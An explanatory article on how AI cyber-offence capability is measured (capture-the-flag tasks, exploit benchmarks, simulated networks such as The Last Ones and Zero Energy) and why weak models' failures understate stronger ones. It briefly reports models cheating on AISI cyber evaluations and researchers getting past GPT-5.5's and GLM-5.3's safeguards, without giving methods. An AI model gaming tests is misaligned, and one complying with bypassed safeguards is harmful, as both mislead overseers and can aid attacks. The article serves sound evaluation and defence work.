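# Evaluating cyber-offence capability across AI models of differing strength

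## What a cyber-offence score measures

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write code and, with suitable software around them, run it, which also lets them attack computers. To measure this ability, a tester sets up a vulnerable system in a closed environment, tells a model to break into it, and records how far the model gets. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has run such tests since 2023. Its April 2026 post *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the best models two years earlier could barely manage beginner-level tasks, while Anthropic's new model carried out multi-stage attacks on small networks by itself.

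A test usually produces one number for each model, either the percentage of tasks or the number of steps it completed. The meaning of that number depends on the kind of test and on many choices that can't be inferred from the model's name.

### Three kinds of test

A narrow task is a self-contained challenge that tests one skill, such as getting past a faulty login page. Most narrow tasks are modelled on capture-the-flag, a game that security professionals play in competitions. As Ghanem (2025) describes it in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a server has a weakness and a hidden string of text called the flag, and the player scores by exploiting the weakness and retrieving the flag. A program can grade the task by comparing the player's string with the flag. The grade is only pass or fail, so a model that got most of the way scores the same as one that never started. Players also post solutions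 to public challenges online, and a model may have seen them in training, so AISI commissions its own challenges. Its suite has 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The levels reflect the experience a human would need, which AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts at under a year for an apprentice-level task and typically more than ten years for an expert-level one.

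Tests of exploit development measure whether a model can turn a flaw that the software's maker has already found and repaired into an exploit, meaning an input or program that gives the attacker control. Anyone who has not installed the repair is still exposed, and the repair shows an attacker where to look. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) used 41 such flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model received the source code, a short description of the flaw and the text of the repair, but no working example of an attack. It was graded on 16 separate capabilities, from reaching the faulty code, through crashing the program, to running code of the attacker's choice. Software checks each capability, so a model cannot pass by claiming success. Many earlier benchmarks stopped at the crash, which is far short of control. A high score is not evidence that a model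 can discover flaws, because the tester identifies the flaw in advance.

A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model has to link many steps into a complete attack. The standard example is AISI's The Last Ones, which imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four subnets, or separate zones. The model starts inside the network with no passwords. It has to explore, find weaknesses, steal credentials, use them to move from machine to machine, and reach a protected database. AISI divides the route into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them all.

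A model that can perform each step of an attack may still fail to link them. If a model gets one try at each of 32 steps and has a 95% chance of succeeding at each, it completes the whole chain in about 19% of its attempts (0.95<sup>32</sup>). At 99% per step, the figure is about 72%. A model on a range can usually go back and try again, so its actual success rate would be higher, but small differences in reliability still matter a lot over a long attack. *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark from Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, is based on the same concern: a model may do well at reconnaissance, exploitation and gaining privileges separately but fail completely when it has to chain them. Some of those failures come from the model's own earlier mistakes, which it wouldn't have time to make in a short task.

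### One attempt, from prompt to recorded result

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) describes how AISI runs long tasks. In a set-up like this, one attempt at The Last Ones goes roughly as follows.

The tester starts a fresh copy of the network and a machine for the model to work from, then gives the model a prompt describing its goal and tools. The model replies with reasoning and a command. A language model by itself can only produce text, so separate software, called the scaffold, picks out the command, runs it and returns the output. The model reads the output and writes its next command, and this loop may repeat hundreds of times.

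Models can process only a limited amount of text at once. When the record of an attempt passes 130,000 tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of one), the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary written by the model. Everything the model reads, writes or reasons through counts towards its token budget, which for The Last Ones is 100 million tokens per attempt. The model gets feedback on whether it has completed the task, but not on partial progress. The attempt ends when the model reaches the final objective or uses up the budget, and a program records how many of the 32 steps the model completed.

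Evaluators then have to check that the model succeeded by using the skill being tested. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators should record successes that bypass the test separately from those that show the skill.

The tester made a choice at nearly every point in this account, so a score applies to a whole configuration: the model version, scaffold, tools, token budget, number of attempts and safeguard settings. The scaffold alone can matter a good deal. AISI staff spent two weeks improving the instructions, tools and structure of an agent built on one leading model, and its success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points without any change to the model. The best scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed. Testers use the term elicitation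 for such efforts to bring out the most a model can do.

Lee and Brumley saw a similar effect on a single V8 flaw. With the uniform scaffold they gave every model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took control of the program's execution flow but did not run code of its own choosing. It did so with OpenAI's own command-line software. The choice of scaffold therefore decided whether a complete exploit would be recorded for that flaw, though one flaw out of 41 is thin evidence about scaffolds in general.

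Tools also affect the score. Anthropic's *AI models are showing a greater ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities* (2026) describes Claude models that completed multi-stage attacks with standard open-source tools, where earlier generations had needed custom ones. The earlier successes therefore depended on the custom tools as well as the model. A larger token budget can also raise a score past the threshold at which a developer would act, as AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* warned. Safeguards, which make a model refuse harmful requests or block its answers, can lower a score. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests run with safeguards disabled and cautions that the results do not describe the models with safeguards enabled.

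Even a model's name can refer to more than one version. AISI later received a newer checkpoint (a version saved during development) of Claude Mythos Preview. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, also from AISI, reports that this checkpoint completed the attack in six of ten attempts on The Last Ones, compared with three for the version in the April post. Published figures for narrow tasks also differ. In AISI's April post, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, while The Decoder's account of AISI's next evaluation gives 68.6%. A different checkpoint or a different selection of tasks might account for the gap, but a reader can't tell from the name and the percentage alone.

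### Success rate, mean steps and best run

Chance plays a part in what a model writes, so the same configuration can complete a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Testers therefore repeat each task, often five or ten times, and condense the results in one of three ways:

- The **success rate** is the number of attempts that complete the task divided by the number of attempts made.
- **Mean steps completed** is the total number of steps over all attempts divided by the number of attempts.
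- The **best run** is the result of the single attempt that got furthest.

In the April test, Mythos Preview made ten attempts at The Last Ones and completed all 32 steps in three of them, a 30% success rate. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, so the other seven must have averaged about 18.

A best run is good evidence that something is possible, but it depends heavily on the number of attempts. A configuration with a true success rate of 10% has a 41% chance of at least one success in five attempts and a 65% chance in ten, so a tester who doubles the attempts will often report a better best run. The success rate does not have this bias, but it is imprecise when there are few attempts. With three successes in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 11% to 60%.

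Mean steps counts partial progress, which is an advantage on a range that few models finish. But it weights every step equally and leaves out later steps that a model might have completed had it reached them. AISI had the second problem with Cooling Tower, a range that imitates an attack on an industrial control system. The April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network and did not finish the range, so AISI could learn little from the result about the model's skill with industrial equipment.

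### Spread over attempts and spread across models

The "distribution" of results can mean two things. The invented figures below illustrate both. Three models of increasing strength made ten attempts at each of four tasks, with the same scaffold, tools and budget. Each cell gives the number of successes.

| | Model A (weakest) | Model B | Model C (strongest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
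| Task 2 | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| Task 3 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Task 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Success rate over all tasks | 30% | 55% | 85% |

Model B completed Task 3 in four of ten attempts. The configuration was the same each time, so the variation is due to chance, and more attempts would give a more precise estimate of Model B's success rate. The full row for Task 3 is 0, 4, 9, and that variation comes from differences between the models. The term "distribution across models" refers to this variation in results among models of differing strength on the same tasks.

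Running more attempts with one model cannot replace testing another. If Model A made another hundred attempts at Task 4 and failed every time, the tester could be confident that its success rate on that task was below 3%, but Model C would still have completed the task in five attempts out of ten. The error bar around Model A's score describes uncertainty about Model A alone, so it need not include Model C's score.

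The spread across one model's attempts is easy to confuse with the spread across models because charts often show both. AISI plots progress on The Last Ones with one line for each model and a shaded band around it, running from that model's worst attempt to its best. The width of a band shows the spread across attempts, and the distance between lines shows the spread across models. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark of realistic ranges, found that current systems' results vary widely from run to run, which is spread across attempts.

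### Who reads the scores

Developers want to know whether a model, used by someone determined to get the most out of it, crosses a threshold at which they would add safeguards or restrict its release. Underestimating the model's capability is the dangerous error, and testing with a weak scaffold or a small budget will lead to it.

Government institutes also want to know how fast capability is changing and what the state should prepare for, which can require a different configuration. When AISI estimates the trend on its narrow tasks, it limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI accepts that this cap understates what the newest models can do, because without it they succeed too often for the tasks to give a usable measurement.

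People who defend networks want to know whether an attacker with a given model could get into a network like theirs, and how soon attackers will have that model. They usually learn about the scores through official advice. After two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

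### Capability in a test and harm in the world

Most tests measure only whether a model can find or exploit a weakness in a target. Harm also requires that someone wants to attack, obtains a capable model and gets it to comply; that the real target has a weakness the model can exploit; and that the defenders fail to stop the attack in time. No score is therefore a direct answer to the defenders' question.

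Most ranges have no defenders. The Last Ones has no staff watching the network and no defensive software, and models aren't penalised for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. The model also starts with access to the network. Ghanem confirmed that AISI's ranges assume this initial access, and described phishing, a common way to gain it, as a risk that others had already documented well. AISI therefore concluded from the April result only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access. Whether it could attack well-defended ones remained open. Realistic monitoring is hard to build into a range, and Ghanem said it is scarce partly because the people with the right skills are busy defending real networks.

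*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested AI attackers with and without active defenders. The attackers' success rates ranged from 41% to 100% on undefended networks, and from 0% to 55% when AI agents defended the same kinds of network. In one scenario the defender kept the attacker from compromising any of the 15 machines, while in another it tripled the time to compromise but did not prevent it. The defenders were software agents with general instructions, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a human security team. Still, the drop suggests that a score from an undefended range overstates what the same configuration would achieve against an alert defender. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders. Irregular has added monitoring tools and simulated employees to its scenarios, though it concedes that no simulation fully reproduces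 a real organisation's defences and people.

Other features of a test make the score lower than what an attacker could achieve. The model normally works alone, with a fairly simple scaffold, whereas a criminal group could guide it or train it further. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*) that his firm's agents had passed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks through additional training and human expertise. He still thought the field was "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

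Safeguards also complicate the comparison. They may not hold, so testing a model with them disabled may be less unfair than it seems, even if the public can use the model only with them on. The Decoder reports that AISI's researchers needed six hours to develop a method that got GPT-5.5 to comply with every malicious cyber request in their test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI couldn't check whether the final ones worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a fault.

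## Why a weak model's failure says little about a stronger model

A common argument about AI and hacking has three steps:

1. Model A failed the task.
2. Model A represents current AI.
3. Therefore the task is beyond current AI.

"Model A failed" usually means that one configuration failed a handful of times, and Model A is often not the strongest model in existence. Even repeated failures by Model A are little evidence about what a stronger model can do. Inferring from them that a stronger model would also fail sounds cautious because the argument starts from a test result and makes no explicit forecast.

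### What a failure rules out

A model may fail a test that another version of the same model passes. OpenAI made GPT-5.6-Cyber by training its general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol on security work and teaching it to refuse fewer risky requests. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of the requests in OpenAI's test of advanced cyber work, such as building chains of exploits, while Sol completed 2%. The training may also have made the model more skilled, so refusals may not explain the whole gap. Still, a tester who saw only Sol's 2% could not have known whether Sol lacked the skill or refused to use it.

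Discussing AISI's ranges, The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* points out that when a model fails at a long attack, the failure does not show whether it lacked security skills or could not keep a plan going. A better scaffold or a larger token budget might fix poor planning without any change to the model.

Even when the configuration stays fixed, a few failures leave a lot of room. If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The largest p for which that chance is still 5% is the 95% one-sided upper bound on the success rate:

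p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

For ten failed attempts, the bound is about 26%, so a configuration that succeeds about a quarter of the time could still fail all ten. The bound is 45% after five failures, 14% after twenty, and 3% after a hundred. For a large number of failures n, it is close to 3/n.

Success rates well below these bounds can still be useful to an attacker. Someone who ran a configuration with a 10% success rate 50 times against the same target would have a 99.5% chance of getting in at least once, provided the failed attempts did not alert anyone.

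The bound allows only for luck. It does not cover a different scaffold, a larger budget or weaker safeguards, let alone a different model.

### "AI cannot do this" is a claim about the best model

Whether current AI can do a task depends on the best configuration available. Write s(c) for the success rate of configuration c on the task. The best that current AI can do is then

C = max s(c), taken over every configuration that exists.

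Testing a single configuration gives a lower bound on C, because C can't be smaller than s(c). If Model A succeeds in 30% of attempts over a long test, C is at least about 30%, and later failures by other models don't lower that bound. If Model A never succeeds, the test shows only that C is at least zero, which was already known. An upper bound on C requires evidence about the strongest configuration, and Model A's failures provide that evidence only if Model A is the strongest.

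For this reason, one genuine success counts for more than many failures.

A weak model's failure at a difficult task is poor evidence that a stronger model would fail, because the weak model would probably fail either way. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that the strongest current model can do the task. A weak model would fail 95% of the time if the strongest model could do the task, and every time if the strongest model could not. Seeing the weak model fail once should lower the evaluator's estimate from 50% to about 49%. If she instead tested the strongest model, and it would succeed in 80% of attempts if it could do the task at all, a single failure should lower her estimate from 50% to about 17%.

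It is also hard to find one model that represents current AI. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports average success rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 on AISI's expert-level tasks. These models come from two leading developers, yet the choice among them changes the result by more than 20 percentage points. The strongest model may also not be public. eSecurity Planet cites an Axios report that OpenAI, shortly before launching GPT-5.6-Cyber, delayed Astra, a model more capable than GPT-5.6-Cyber, because of its hacking ability.

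In a 2024 study, Richard Fang and colleagues tested ten language models on 15 one-day vulnerabilities, which are publicly disclosed flaws that some users have not yet patched. Every model had the same scaffold and the public description of each flaw. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15, or 87%, with up to five attempts at each. The other nine models, GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models, exploited none, so testing only those nine would have given no sign that a stronger model could succeed.

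Fang and colleagues also found that without the public description, GPT-4 exploited only 7% of the flaws. They took this as reassuring, since an attacker who needs the description can't use the model to find new flaws. But the result showed a limit of GPT-4 in that configuration, and later models have found previously unknown flaws in real products.

Statements that no model can do a task have gone out of date in the same way. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level tasks, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on most attempts. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, no model had completed the Cooling Tower range. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a newer version of Mythos then completed it.

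Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes the same pattern on the company's private tasks. Leading models scored near zero on a hard tier until mid-2025 and roughly 60% by late autumn. Irregular changed its scaffolds over that period, so better models explain only part of the rise. Even so, a weak model's failure is little evidence that a stronger model would fail in an attacker's hands, because the attacker can use a better scaffold too.

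### Small gains at each step

Such sudden rises happen partly because an attack has many steps. In the simple 32-step chain described earlier, with one independent try at each step, a model that is 90% reliable per step completes the chain in about 3% of attempts (0.9<sup>32</sup>), while one that is 98% reliable completes it in about 52% (0.98<sup>32</sup>).

| Reliability per step | Completes all 32 steps | Chance that ten attempts all fail |
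|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 99% |
| 90% | 3% | 71% |
| 95% | 19% | 12% |
| 98% | 52% | below 0.1% |

Counting errors helps explain the jump. A model that is 90% reliable makes an average of 3.2 errors in 32 tries, so it rarely completes a run without one. At 98% reliability, the average falls to 0.64, and an error-free run is more likely than not.

A test of single steps could easily miss this difference. Given ten tries at one step, the 98% model would usually succeed every time, but so would the 90% model in about 35% of tests. The two models might therefore look equally good on narrow tasks, even though in ten attempts at the full range, the 90% model would probably fail every time and the 98% model would succeed about half the time.

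Retries raise the completion rate. If a model repairs a share r of its failed steps, its effective reliability at each step rises from p to p + (1 − p)r. With p = 90%, a model that repairs none of its failed steps completes the chain in 3% of attempts. A model with the same p that repairs 80% of them has an effective reliability of 98% and completes the chain in 52% of attempts. Both models are equally reliable on a first try, so they would get the same score on narrow tasks that allow only one try.

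Recovery also breaks the assumption that the steps are independent. Repairing an early mistake uses up tokens that the model needs later. What it learns from a failed approach may help with a later step, while a false belief about the network may cause every later step to fail. If the model lacks the knowledge that a step requires, repeated attempts will probably fail in the same way. The true completion rate may therefore be well above or well below the product of the per-step success rates.

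In late 2025, Irregular identified recovery as one of the main weaknesses of the models it tested. They were good at writing individual commands but poor at sustaining a strategy, keeping track of the state of the network and abandoning an approach that wasn't working, and long chains of steps were an effective barrier. The company warned against treating these limits as stable, and AISI's results a year later support that warning.

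### The Zero Energy test

AISI published its test of three OpenAI models on the Zero Energy range on 1 December 2026. The range simulates the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, as Constantin reports. AISI had deliberately left a weak route for models to find in its earlier ranges. Zero Energy had no such route, so a model could succeed only through unintended weaknesses.

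Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every attempt to solve the range. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs.

Chance is a poor explanation for the difference. By the same reasoning as for zero successes, n successes in n attempts give a 95% one-sided lower bound of 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> on the success rate. This bound is 78% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 76% for GPT-6 Astra, though counting the interrupted run as a failure would lower GPT-6 Astra's to about 66%. A model that fails three times in a row has an upper bound of 63%, which is below all of these, and every further failure lowers it.

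If AISI had tested only Sol, it would have correctly found that Sol could not break into a hardened network with no planted route, but it could easily have concluded, wrongly, that no AI could yet do so. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into one in tests that AISI ran from 10 to 13 November, about four months after Sol's release. AISI's staff had seen as many results from earlier models as almost anyone, but its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that they had expected the range to hold for much longer.

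Greater reliability at familiar steps may not fully explain the Astra models' success. AISI observed both models forming hypotheses about the network, running experiments, and building or repairing their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its ranges before. If that behaviour was necessary for success, a tester could not have forecast the result by measuring how reliably Sol performed standard techniques.

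The perfect scores are also lower bounds. Both Astra models solved every completed run, so the success rate doesn't distinguish them, but GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper. Its median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. GPT-6 Astra's median solution took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". It also thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

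Several features of the test limit what it shows about real attacks. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and the range had automated security controls but nobody watching for intruders. The range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but less to search through.

AISI also made a set-up mistake that gave the models more access to internal systems than it intended. They had no login credentials, but they effectively started like an attacker who already had a foothold inside the network, so the result is weak evidence about breaking in from outside. Thesis9 describes the mistake without distinguishing between the three models, so the mistake probably doesn't explain why Sol failed where the others succeeded. In the next version, AISI plans to run separate tests for starting outside the network and starting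 with a foothold.

### Large gains in some skills and none in others

Zero Energy is a single network, and its results were all or nothing. Irregular compared GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on a much wider set of tasks. The largest part of the comparison used FrontierCyber, a benchmark of 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Irregular gives the model a verifiable goal but does not plant a flaw or lay out a route. Depending on the challenge, the model may have to find a zero-day, a flaw that the product's maker does not yet know about.

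Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol solved 34 of the challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. The table gives these results by difficulty tier, along with results from two other Irregular suites.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
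| CyScenarioBench (long attacks) | 27% | 59% |
| Narrow tasks: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Narrow tasks: vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Narrow tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

Sol failed 192 of the FrontierCyber challenges. GPT-6 Astra solved at least 52 of those, even if it also solved every challenge that Sol had solved. The conclusion that the challenges Sol failed were "beyond current AI" would therefore have been wrong for more than a quarter of them as soon as GPT-6 Astra existed.

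Sol's scores were also a poor guide to where GPT-6 Astra would improve. Irregular sorts the challenges by predicted difficulty, but Sol did about equally well on the Easy, Medium and Hard tiers. Someone looking only at those results might reasonably have expected similar gains on all three. GPT-6 Astra scored 49 percentage points higher than Sol on the Easy tier and 15 points higher on the Medium tier. The difficulty labels are imperfect even for GPT-6 Astra, which did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. A more dependable measure of difficulty needs results from several models.

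Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol had already found several zero-days in widely used software and mobile devices. GPT-6 Astra then found and exploited others that Sol had not identified. A software maker who had checked a product with Sol and found nothing would therefore have had no good reason to assume that the next model couldn't find flaws in it.

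The results from the other two suites are consistent with small gains in reliability at each step adding up to large gains over long attacks. On narrow tasks in network attack and exploitation, Sol already scored 94% and 85%, which left little room for improvement. On CyScenarioBench, where the model has to carry an attack through many stages, the average success rate more than doubled. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before. Better planning could also have produced this pattern, and the averages alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

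Evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, hardly changed. Both models scored about 50%, which seems to leave plenty of room for an improvement to show, unlike a score near 0% or 100%. The test could still have missed an improvement if both models always passed the same half of the tasks and always failed the other half. Even so, the flat score is good evidence that a model can become much better at finding and exploiting flaws without getting better at avoiding detection.

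Sol's successor may still fail at some of the tasks Sol failed at. On evasion, Sol's score turned out to be an accurate guide to GPT-6 Astra's, but nobody could have known that without testing GPT-6 Astra. Evasion matters a good deal because Zero Energy had no defenders to hide from, so it did not test this skill.

Neither model solved any Elite-tier challenges, and Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Because GPT-6 Astra was one of the strongest models available at the time, this result is much better evidence about current AI than Sol's score of zero was. But it covers only GPT-6 Astra in one configuration, so it should be interpreted with the same care.

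### When partial progress does predict success

One might object that testers also see partial progress. If a weak model completes half of an attack, a stronger one will presumably get further, so a careful tester should not be surprised when the stronger model completes the attack.

In the simple 32-step chain, a model that is 80% reliable at each step completes an average of 4 steps before its first failure. At 90% it completes about 9, and at 98% about 23. The 80% and 90% models would probably both fail to finish the chain in ten attempts, so their success rates would look the same, but the average number of steps completed would show that the 90% model is well ahead.

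The published results for The Last Ones roughly fit this pattern. In the simple chain, Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps corresponds to a reliability of about 97.6% per step and a completion rate of about 46%. It completed three of ten attempts, a shortfall that chance could easily explain. This is more a check on the formula than a forecast, because the average includes the three completed attempts. Progress across models has also been fairly orderly. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped partway through the range, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later completed it in a minority of attempts, and a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in a majority.

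Partial progress is most informative when the remaining steps call for skills the model has already shown. The main obstacle is then unreliability, and failed attempts will tend to stop in different places. If they all stop at the same place, the model probably lacks something specific, and the number of steps it completed before that point does little to predict when a later model will get past it. Mythos Preview's first attempts at Cooling Tower had this problem.

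The tester also needs a way to measure partial progress, which pass-or-fail tasks do not offer. This is harder with Zero Energy, because it has no planted route and its builders could not list the steps of a successful attack in advance. A model may explore such a network for hours without the tester knowing whether it is any closer to a way in.

Progress on one test may not carry over to another. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed The Last Ones, as The Decoder reports, but failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Anyone who relied on the first result would have been too optimistic about Sol. They would also have underestimated GPT-6 Astra if they had judged it by Sol's failure on Zero Energy.

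Where partial progress is a good guide, a model that regularly gets most of the way through an attack gives a tester good reason to expect a stronger one to finish it, but a model that gets nowhere is much weaker evidence that a stronger one will fail. The models that Irregular tested before mid-2025 scored near zero on its hard tasks, and so did the nine weaker models in the study by Fang and colleagues. It is even harder to predict when stronger models will start to succeed. Even AISI's trend estimates, which rest on many models, were too low for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

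## Choosing which models to test

The choice of models depends on the question. "Can any AI break into a hardened network?" is about the strongest model in existence, whoever controls it. "Could a criminal with a few hundred dollars do it?" is about the models that a criminal can get, and the strongest may not be among them. "How fast is the risk growing?" needs models from several dates. A tester can get from a question to a list of models as follows:

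1. Write the question down with a skill, a date and a group of users, such as what anyone at all could do to a small company network in December 2026.
2. List the models that those users could have had on that date, including any whose safeguards they could plausibly get round.
3. Pick the strongest model on that skill, going by cyber results and not by general rankings. If two models lead on different tests, take both.
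4. Add weaker and cheaper models until the set includes one that will probably fail.
5. Add at least one older model that earlier tests covered.
6. Record the exact version of each model, and count a second version as a second model.

### The strongest closed model

The developer of a closed model keeps its parameters private and sells access through its own service. The strongest models have usually been closed, so a test without closed models usually misses the highest level of capability. On AISI's Zero Energy range, Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, failed all 12 of its attempts, and so did Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A test of only those two models would not have shown that OpenAI's Astra models succeeded there.

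Which model is strongest can depend on the benchmark. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared seven models on two public cyber benchmarks. Claude Opus 4 came first on CVE-Bench with 66.7%, just ahead of GPT-5 with 65.6%. On Cybench, GPT-5 scored 73.5% and Opus 4 scored 46.9%, slightly below OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. A tester who had chosen Opus 4 for its CVE-Bench score would have understated the best available result on Cybench by more than 26 percentage points.

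### Is the strongest model enough?

Testing only the strongest model is nearly enough for a developer deciding whether its newest model crosses a threshold. If the strongest model is at least as good as every other model at every task, the others will fail every task it fails, so its results set an upper bound on theirs.

The strongest model on one task may not be the strongest on another. CAISI's two benchmarks rank the models differently. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in real software, but did worse than Western models on other security benchmarks. Because models' skills are this uneven, the bound holds only for the tasks on which the tester has checked it.

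Cost is another reason to test weaker models. AISI estimated that one attempt at The Last Ones with the full 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. An attacker could therefore make 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Suppose, hypothetically, that the expensive model succeeds 30% of the time and the cheaper one 2%. The chance of at least one success in 71 attempts with the cheaper model is 1 − 0.98<sup>71</sup>, or 76%, so the attacker would do better to spend the money on the weaker model. This holds only if the attacker can keep trying after failures and the cheaper model's success rate is above zero. V4-Pro got less far on The Last Ones than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its success rate on the whole attack may well be zero.

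The last reason to test weaker models too is access, since an upper bound on what AI can do may be far above what most attackers can do this year. How many people could carry out an attack depends largely on the weakest model that can complete it, and finding that model requires testing more than the strongest one.

### Open-weight models and attackers' access

Developers can limit who uses a closed model, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. They can also monitor use, block harmful requests and ban accounts. These controls depend on the developer running the model. A developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that anyone who downloads one can run it on a private system, and can often train away its tendency to refuse.

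The safeguards on recent open-weight models have been weak even when nobody has removed them. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu. However, Kimi K3.1 Pro also refused none of the tasks set by AISI, which has no such interest.

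An attack with such a model can be fairly cheap. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) puts the computing cost at about $1,000 for GLM-5.3 to build a working attack on the Firefox browser from fixes that had not yet reached users.

A test that omits the strongest open-weight model misses abilities that no developer can withdraw. General rankings are a poor way to find that model, because a model's cyber ability can differ from its overall ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall, but with Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on cyber ability.

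### How AISI measured the open-weight gap

The open-weight gap is the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. Defenders can use that time to prepare, because it is roughly how long closed-model developers can control who has a new ability.

AISI estimated the gap in July 2026 by pairing models with similar results. It used 70 of its narrow tasks, chosen to allow comparison with older results. Of these, 18 were for people with technical experience but little security experience, 25 were at apprentice level, 19 at practitioner level and 8 at expert level. Each model made five attempts per task, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI then looked for the closed model with the closest success rates and compared release dates. On The Last Ones, it paired models by the average number of steps they completed in ten attempts.

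| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 70 narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | none; below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 7 months |

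AISI estimates an overall gap of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models. The gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months AISI found in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The true gap may be slightly narrower still, because AISI did not tune its set-up to get the most out of the open-weight models.

The match on narrow tasks held at all four levels of difficulty, though the evidence at the expert level is weak. Each model makes only 40 attempts there, five at each of eight tasks, so two equally strong models could easily score 10 percentage points apart.

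The choice of closed models can also bias the estimate. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post on measuring the gap, describes a winner's curse, in which the first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky result. If testers run more closed models than open-weight ones, a lucky closed model will tend to cross early, and the gap will look longer than it is.

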